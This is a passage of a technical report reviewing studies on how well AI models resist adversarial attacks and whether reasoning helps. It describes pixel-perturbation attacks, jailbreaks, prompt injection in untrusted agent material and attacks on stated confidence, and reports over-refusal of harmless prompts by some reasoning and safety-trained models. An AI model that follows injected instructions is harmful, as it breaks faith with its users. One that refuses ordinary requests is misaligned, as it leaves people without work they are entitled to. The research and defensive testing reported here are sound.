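Most of the experiments compare three related models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no training on attacked images. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 has an image encoder fine-tuned on attacked images, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 was trained on attacked images with changes of up to 8/255, first in training the image encoder and then in training the model to follow instructions. On attacked versions of four captioning and question-answering tests, LLaVA averaged 1.0, FARE-LLaVA 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA 61.5.

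McDonald and colleagues first tested whether a protective instruction helped these models. They used a picture with an insulting refusal written on it, and the attacker altered its pixels to make the model repeat that text. They instructed the model to describe the picture without being influenced by any text in it, and wrote a correct description as the start of the model's answer. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the attacker's text.

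| Model | Instruction and written opening | Loss after 100 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | No | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Yes | 2.9 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | No | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Yes | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | No | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Yes | 21.2 | 21.1 |

Only Delta2 clearly benefited. The result is less general than it looks in the table, because the instruction had little effect when the researchers left out the written opening, and an operator can't normally supply a correct description of a picture in advance. Each figure is also an average of only two runs, and none of the models was reasoning at length.

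The next experiment increased compute by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. The attacker tried to make a model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture, and the researchers counted how many gradient steps this took. When changes of up to 64/255 were allowed, five copies of the instruction raised the average from 25.4 to 63.2 steps for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. FARE gained little at that limit, but at 16/255, which is closer to the attacks it was trained on, its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps.

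These figures measure the attacker's effort, and an attack that takes 63 steps still succeeds. At 64/255, an attacker can also change what the picture shows. The successful attacks on Delta2 gave a football a visibly cube-like shape, so the answer "cube" was no longer clearly wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning on attacked pictures

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard, which has clean and attacked versions of 200 pictures. The three models chose one of 30 labels for each picture, either directly or after writing a description of it.

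| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The researchers report a significant benefit on attacked pictures for FARE and Delta2, but not for LLaVA, whose p-value of 0.042 missed their threshold of 0.01. This doesn't establish that the models benefited by different amounts. LLaVA gained 6.5 points and Delta2 gained 11, and that 4.5-point difference could easily be chance because, judging from the p-values, its standard error is about 5 points.

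Reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy by 12.5 points on clean pictures but only 6.5 on attacked ones. Two much larger models without special training on attacks also gained less on attacked pictures, so size alone didn't solve the problem. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 57.0% to 67.5% on clean pictures, but only from 13.0% to 18.0% on attacked ones. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points on clean pictures and half a point on attacked ones.

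The best-controlled experiment used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images and compared the fine-tuned model with the original. They fixed the number of reasoning tokens and ran the test 30 times at each token count. When reasoning grew to thousands of tokens per image, only the fine-tuned model became significantly more accurate on attacked images.

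In one example, both models received an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The fine-tuned model mentioned the snout 28 times and named the insect correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, reported that it was absent and gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned several encoders with different limits on the pixel changes. Those trained with small limits were more accurate on attacked pictures before any real reasoning, but less accurate on clean ones. They also gained less from reasoning than encoders trained with larger limits. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the available improvement. Some robustness may therefore be necessary for reasoning to help, but more robustness doesn't always lead to a larger gain.

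The attacks in this experiment were static, because the Attack-Bard pictures had been prepared using other models. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned InternVL could optimise pictures against its encoder and its reasoning together, which might reduce the gain.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some newer models reason in vectors instead of text. These *latent reasoning* models typically replace a long written explanation with around ten vectors, which saves computation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five that work on text and three that also read images. It compared them with models that reason in words, including some that the latent models were built from.

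For the text models, a white-box attacker added a five-token prefix to a school math problem. For the image models, the attacker changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The table shows three latent models below their base models.

| Model | Reasons in | Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Words | Mathematics | 40.67% | 25.33% |
| CODI | Vectors | Mathematics | 56.00% | 3.89% |
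| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | Mathematics | 77.33% | 61.44% |
| CoLaR | Vectors | Mathematics | 27.33% | 0.22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Words | Visual search | 42.00% | 8.67% |
| LVR | Vectors | Visual search | 72.00% | 0.33% |

The latent model was less robust in every pair, although the image attack also defeated the word-based model most of the time. The models in each pair share a starting point but not all their later training, so the form of reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

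The attack may also work better on latent models because it uses gradients to raise the probability of a wrong answer. Gradients pass smoothly through vectors, but choosing one word at a time, as word-based models do, interrupts them. For images, the attacker optimised the model's preference just before reasoning began, and a long written explanation leaves more room for that preference to change. Word-based reasoning may correct early errors, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or it may only weaken this attack. The latent models also did worse against irrelevant sentences containing numbers, an attack that needs no gradients, although it was fixed in advance.

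Chen and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer by giving models the original question with the reasoning they had produced under attack. For Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in words, accuracy fell from 70.67% to 35.33%. For LVR on visual search, it stayed at 72.00%, even when the researchers replaced every reasoning vector with zeros. LVR's reasoning step had no measurable effect on that test, so it couldn't have protected the model. Among the text models, the same swap cut CoLaR's accuracy from 27.33% to 1.00% but barely affected RoT's.

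Any tester can swap out a model's reasoning in this way before measuring robustness. If the answers don't change, there is little support for the claim that the reasoning makes the model safer. A natural candidate for this test would be the latent robot model in the earlier comparison of vision-language-action models, which failed every attacked task no matter how many steps it took.

### Reasoning on and off

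Operators can switch extended reasoning on or off in some models, so the same model can be tested both ways. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used such models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare.

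The organisers describe their evidence on inference-time compute as inconclusive. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than would be expected from Google's non-reasoning models.

These results are less favourable than those for o1, but the tests were harder. Skilled people adapted their attacks for prize money, and the agents had to apply realistic rules while reading untrusted material. Attacks hidden in that material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. This suggests that the agents often failed to separate instructions from data. That separation is the first of the four conditions for o1, and extra reasoning may not provide it. Some attackers also exploited the agents' reasoning by inserting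 text that resembled the model's own thoughts.

When a model has no switch for reasoning, testers can compare separate models of the same size and family. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) did this with ordinary and jailbreak prompts. One pair was the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-4B, which answers directly, and the "Thinking" version. On ordinary prompts without worked examples, the Thinking version had a false-positive rate of 63.03%, against 17.80% for the Instruct version. With five examples in the prompt, the Thinking version had the lower rate, 12.31% against 42.50%, so a test using only one of these formats would have missed the reversal.

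Refusals complicate the comparison between another pair of models. On jailbreak prompts with five examples, the reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 89.36%, compared with 64.39% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But DeepScaleR refused 68.28% of these prompts, while Qwen almost never refused. DeepScaleR also refused 64.70% of the ordinary prompts in the same test, so its higher score came with a large loss of usefulness.

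The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of attack. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared groups of reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the reasoning models were more vulnerable to some kinds of attack and less vulnerable to others.

| Attack | Success on non-reasoning models | Success on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious web code in the output | 33.11% | 4.40% |
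| General prompt injection | 67.39% | 58.24% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.62% | 41.51% |
| Added suffixes | 7.70% | 29.90% |

Averaged over these four attacks, the reasoning models do slightly better, at 33.5% against 36.5%. That average depends on how many attacks of each kind a tester includes. An attacker who can choose the method would use whichever works best on the target model, so the separate rates are more useful.

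### Training models to apply rules

Longer reasoning can't help a model apply a rule it doesn't know. In *Deliberative Alignment*, published in December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem by teaching models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and training them to reason about the relevant rules before answering. They reported that the models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. Because the method both teaches models the rules and trains them to apply those rules, its benefit can't be credited to the length of reasoning alone.

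Training can also reduce jailbreaks in models that don't reason at length. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained to be safe are usually more certain of each word when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability across more possible next words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy per token was 0.477 in safe refusals and 1.161 in harmful answers.

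The researchers used this difference to train models. A model wrote several responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and the training rewarded those with the lowest entropy. Nobody labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They tested each version with 20 jailbreak methods. The table gives average attack success rates, converted from the defence rates in the paper.

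| Model | Before extra training | After preference training | After confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

Preference training achieved most of the improvement in three of the four models and more than half of it in the fourth. Confidence training had a clearer advantage in ordinary use. On a test of conversational answers in which each original model scores 50, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.7 after preference training and 51.9 after confidence training.

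As a control, Shen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random rewards, and its attack success rate hardly changed, at 14.8%. When they rewarded high entropy instead of low, the rate rose to 27.9%. The benefit therefore came from the confidence signal and not from extra training in general. However, the method depends on earlier safety training because it rewards whatever a model is most certain about. A model that confidently complied with harmful requests would probably become worse.

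Most of the 20 attacks were static, meaning they used prompts prepared in advance, so the researchers also ran three adaptive attacks on the trained models. Confidence training stopped every attempt by one of these, a random search, on the Llama models, but only 71% to 89% on the Qwen models. That is below the 89% or more that the paper's summary gives for both static and adaptive attacks. Preference training stopped 90% to 100% of attempts by the gradient-based attack.

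With longer confidence training, the models sometimes began to refuse harmless questions, so the researchers recommend stopping before this becomes a problem. Comparisons of such methods should therefore measure both the attack success rate and refusals of harmless requests at the same stage of training.

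## Results for confidence and repeatability when models reason

Longer reasoning can change how repeatable a model's mistakes are and how well its confidence predicts them, but the change is not always an improvement. Most of the evidence comes from tests without an attacker.

### Repeated mistakes and varying mistakes

When a model answers one question many times, it may keep making the same mistake or its answers may vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases with a standard result from statistics:

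error = squared bias + variance

Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how far its individual answers are from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error, over all questions, that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The score is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if the average answer is right and only individual runs go wrong.

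An answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of squared differences between this list and the correct answer's list, averaged over the runs. In the table, the model answers a question ten times and the correct option is A.

| Answers in ten runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
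| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model that is right nine times out of ten has the highest error-incoherence score, although its answers are fairly easy to predict. A high score therefore means that a model's errors are erratic, not that the model is erratic overall.

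If every question has only one possible wrong answer, error-incoherence equals (1 − C) / (4 · (1 − a)), where C is outcome consistency and a is accuracy. System A from the earlier examples, which always fails on the same inputs, scores 0, and system B scores 0.6. Under this formula, if accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and outcome consistency stays the same, error-incoherence quadruples. A tester should therefore report bias and variance separately as well as the ratio.

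### Where models reason longer, their mistakes vary more

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

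The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they ran the model three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, whereas outcome consistency measures variation on an identical input. Their main results for multiple-choice questions also use a logarithmic version of the error, but the squared version gave similar results.

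They first sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, and on the software tasks it rose with the number of actions. The formula doesn't force this result, since a model that always made the same mistake on the hardest questions would score 0 on them. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern.

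To remove differences in difficulty between questions, the researchers compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for software tasks. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while average accuracy was similar in both halves. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the variation, because a confusing set of examples or an early mistake could make a run both longer and less stable.

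Error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions as the Qwen3 models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on both. On the hardest questions, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

### Why a larger budget can have the opposite effect

The same study found that asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4. This does not contradict the comparison of long and short runs, because the two results concern different questions.

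A model may write more on some runs because it has encountered a contradiction, which may also make its answer less stable. Longer runs can therefore be less stable even if their length isn't the cause, and cutting them short wouldn't necessarily help. By contrast, the operator chooses the budget for every run. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget helps by giving the model room to notice and correct mistakes, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't publish how their budget settings work.

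The effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs. An operator could therefore treat an unusually long run as a warning sign, but this does not imply that a lower budget would make the model more repeatable. The o1 results in the previous section followed the same pattern.

Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same.

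Averaging several answers makes a system more repeatable but not necessarily more correct. One model in the table gives the correct answer, A, four times and the wrong answer, B, six times. Averaging eight answers cuts its variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 0.4 to about 0.08. But the average still favours B, so a system that returns the option with the highest average will usually be wrong, and more often than before. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because they can't undo an action and try again.

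None of these tasks included an attacker. A tester could apply the measure to saved attacked inputs, but an attack that produces the same wrong answer every time would score 0, just as it gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether an attacker can change the confidence a model states in words or numbers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four are older models without special training in long reasoning. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning about everyday facts.

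The attacker made small changes to the wording or spelling that were meant to preserve the meaning, and searched for those that lowered the stated confidence most. In one version, the attacker replaced, swapped or removed words. On average, this lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by 17.6 percentage points where it had an effect and 7.6 points over all questions. It also changed 42% of the answers that were originally correct. On GPT-4o, the same attack lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points where it had an effect.

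Asking for more reasoning did not protect GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of questions on which this attack lowered its confidence.

| What the prompt asked for | Misconceptions | Medicine | Multi-step facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 9.0% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 21.5% | 32.0% | 24.5% |
| A confidence for each step as well | 58.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

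These effects come from a prompt, so a model trained to reason may behave differently. The last method also produced much lower confidence before any attack, and Obadinma and Zhu found that low confidence was generally easier to reduce further.

The largest shift came from adding an optimised phrase to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. In one combination of model, question set and prompting method, the phrase lowered average confidence by 29.5 points, while random words related to confidence lowered it by 1.3. Averaged over all tests on Llama-3-8B, optimised phrases lowered confidence by 10.3 points and random words by 0.3. On GPT-3.5, the figures were only 1.6 and 0.8.

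The random words are an inert control of the kind described earlier. On Llama-3-8B, they changed 45.2% of the answers that had been correct, while the optimised phrases changed 55.9%. Most of the changes therefore came from adding almost any such text, although the fall in confidence depended on the optimisation.

The attacks left the models noticeably underconfident, which mainly makes them less useful. If an operator accepts answers with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a person, an attack that lowers a correct answer's confidence from 90% to 72% causes an unnecessary review. Attacks that raise the confidence of wrong answers would be more dangerous, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't test them. They expected such attacks to have less room to raise confidence because the models were already highly confident.

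Attacks that don't target confidence can still cause the more dangerous failure, in which a model stays confident as its accuracy falls. Obadinma and Zhu compared ordinary film-review sentences with attacked versions from an existing benchmark. The attacks reduced accuracy, while confidence fell by 5% at most. Confidence that hardly changes when accuracy falls is a poor warning of errors, though Obadinma and Zhu describe the scores as robust to these attacks. In another test, they removed words from questions, starting with the most important. As they removed more words, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of a question was missing.

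Existing defences helped little. Defences that reworded the prompt or made small random changes to it altered the model's confidence even when there was no attack. Two filters for suspicious text missed most of the successful attacks in most tests.

### When reasoning hides doubt about the answer

The entropy of a model's answer is another measure of confidence, and an operator might reject answers with high entropy. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested whether this measure still works when a vision-language model reasons before it answers.

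The main test used 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph. Its "adversarial" version asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a fork when the photograph shows a plate. These questions are misleading, but nobody optimised them against a model or altered the pixels, so the results apply to difficult ordinary inputs rather than to attacks as defined elsewhere in this report.

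Singal measured how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones, using only cases where the model answered "yes". The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is no better than chance) for the answer and for the reasoning text.

| Model | Share of questions with reasoning | Answer entropy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.899 | none |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 0.492 | 0.647 |
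| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 99% | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 50% | 0.602 | 0.608 |

For the Qwen model that reasons, the entropy of the answer contained no useful information about whether the answer was right. To see how this can happen, suppose a model would give "yes" a probability of 70% without reasoning. If it reasons first, it may consider both possibilities and then write that the object is probably there. "Yes" then has a probability of 99%, because it is the only answer that fits what the model has just written. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08, even though the picture is no clearer. The final probability measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

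The entropy and length of the reasoning text can both preserve some of the model's earlier uncertainty. Length did better than entropy on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.710, and longer reasoning was again a sign of less reliable answers.

GLM's answer entropy remained useful, so the result for Qwen doesn't apply to every reasoning model, and the outcome seems to depend on training. Qwen's Instruct and Thinking versions differ in their training as well as in whether they write out their reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

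The samples of errors are small too. Qwen's Thinking version wrongly answered "yes" only 34 times, so its AUROC figures have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The loss compared with 0.899 is large enough to be clear despite that margin, but the advantage of reasoning entropy over answer entropy is less certain.

Singal also combined POPE with HallusionBench, a harder set of questions about illusions, charts and edited images. The combined AUROC for reasoning entropy was 0.786, higher than on either set alone (0.647 and 0.764). The combined figure probably overstates the measure's value, because the harder set has both more errors and longer, less certain reasoning, so part of the score comes from telling the two sets apart.

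An operator mainly needs to know how accurate the system is after it has rejected its least certain answers. The Thinking version gave no clear answer to 22.1% of the POPE questions. Singal also rejected the 20% of its remaining answers that had the longest reasoning. That left answers to 62.7% of the questions, and 93.8% of those were right. The Instruct version, which doesn't reason, was more accurate and easier to filter on this task. When Singal used its answer entropy to decide what to reject, it answered 63.0% of the questions and got 96.7% of those right.

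A threshold chosen on one kind of input may also work badly on another. When Singal applied the length threshold from POPE to HallusionBench, the system answered only 23.2% of the questions, with 88.7% accuracy. With the matching threshold for reasoning entropy, it answered 45.5%, with 91.0% accuracy. Both thresholds kept the error rate fairly low on the unfamiliar questions but left more than half of them unanswered.

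All these results come from generating the most likely word at each step. Singal notes that adding randomness might make answer entropy useful again. Another option is to run the whole reasoning process several times and compare the final answers.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer, and a reliable model should decline them or ask for more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Others contain false assumptions, ask about events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer.

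The benchmark also includes answerable questions. The main measure is abstention *recall*, the share the model declines of the questions it should decline. Another language model judged whether each response counted as declining.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Abstention was worse after reasoning training, by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such models are strongest. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer.

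The s1.1 model became more accurate on answerable questions while its abstention recall fell, so failed training doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now well behind the leading systems. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers checked it on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge makes different mistakes on reasoning models' answers, grading errors could account for some of the measured drop.

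The models often seem to have noticed the problem, because their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did. An operator could check the reasoning for doubt, but this would produce false alarms. When the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more answerable questions as declined, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and question itself.

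A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), supports the view that these models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to decline it, and it proposes a way to improve their abstention. This view is more hopeful than Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the failures to a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, because a developer would only have to get the model to use information it already has. Kirichenko and colleagues' own results partly support the more hopeful view, since an instruction describing when to decline improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

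Reasoning models can also decline too often. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave no clear answer to more than a fifth of the POPE questions, all of which had an answer, while the Instruct version always gave a clear answer. A tester needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to tell whether a model has become better at declining only when it should, or just more or less likely to answer in general.

### Why rewarding correct answers can encourage overconfidence

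Developers often train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer automatically. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer, so it should always guess. A wrong answer also earns 0 whether the model states it with 99% confidence or 10%.

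This reward doesn't directly favour high confidence, but it doesn't discourage it either. Training may then reinforce giving definite answers, because only those earn points. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that something like this explains their results.

Some evidence for this explanation comes from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved during the first two stages, when the models learned from example responses and from human preferences, but got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The two reasoning models in the main comparison are weaker evidence because they learned mostly by imitating written examples of reasoning and did not go through reinforcement learning themselves.

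### Training models to report their confidence

Changing the reward can remove the incentive to be overconfident. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer, using this reward:

- 2c − c² if the answer is correct
- −c² if the answer is wrong

If a model states confidence c and its true chance of being correct is p, its average reward is 2pc − c². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average if it states 0.3, but loses 0.27 if it states 0.9. When c equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also has an incentive to find better answers. The reward is equivalent to 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score.

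The researchers tested the model on factual questions, including some that require combining several facts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

Reporting the new accuracy, 35.8%, as the confidence for every answer would also remove the calibration error, but the Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.230. The trained model's score of 0.166 is clearly better, so its confidence helps identify which answers are wrong, although it still gets nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong.

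The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Such errors matter most to an operator who automatically accepts confident answers. The paper describes two ways of sorting the errors, one based on the stated confidence and one on a language model's reading of the reasoning, so these percentages are less certain than the scores in the table.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure, so that software could look up more information before the model answered. The rewards were:

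| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If adding the marker doesn't change the answer, it raises the expected reward when the chance of being correct is below 4/7, or about 57%. The four reward values therefore set the threshold for expressing doubt, and a developer could move it by changing them.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after it. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because more responses ended with an answer in the required format (58.9% before training and 99.9% after) and not because the model knew more. Among responses in that format, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

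These headline results come from ordinary factual questions without an attacker. Training may have taught the model to detect the kinds of mistake it commonly makes on such questions, but an attacker would search for a mistake it doesn't detect. The results don't show whether the improvement would hold on attacked inputs or on questions very different from those used in training.

A tester could measure how calibration training affects a model's confidence under attack by attacking the model before and after the training, searching for answers that are both wrong and confident. The most useful result would be the share of attacked inputs that produce a wrong answer above the operator's confidence threshold. Obadinma and Zhu expected attacks to have little room to raise confidence because ordinary models are already so confident. But a model that has learned to state 30% confidence when it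 is probably wrong leaves much more room for an attacker to raise it.
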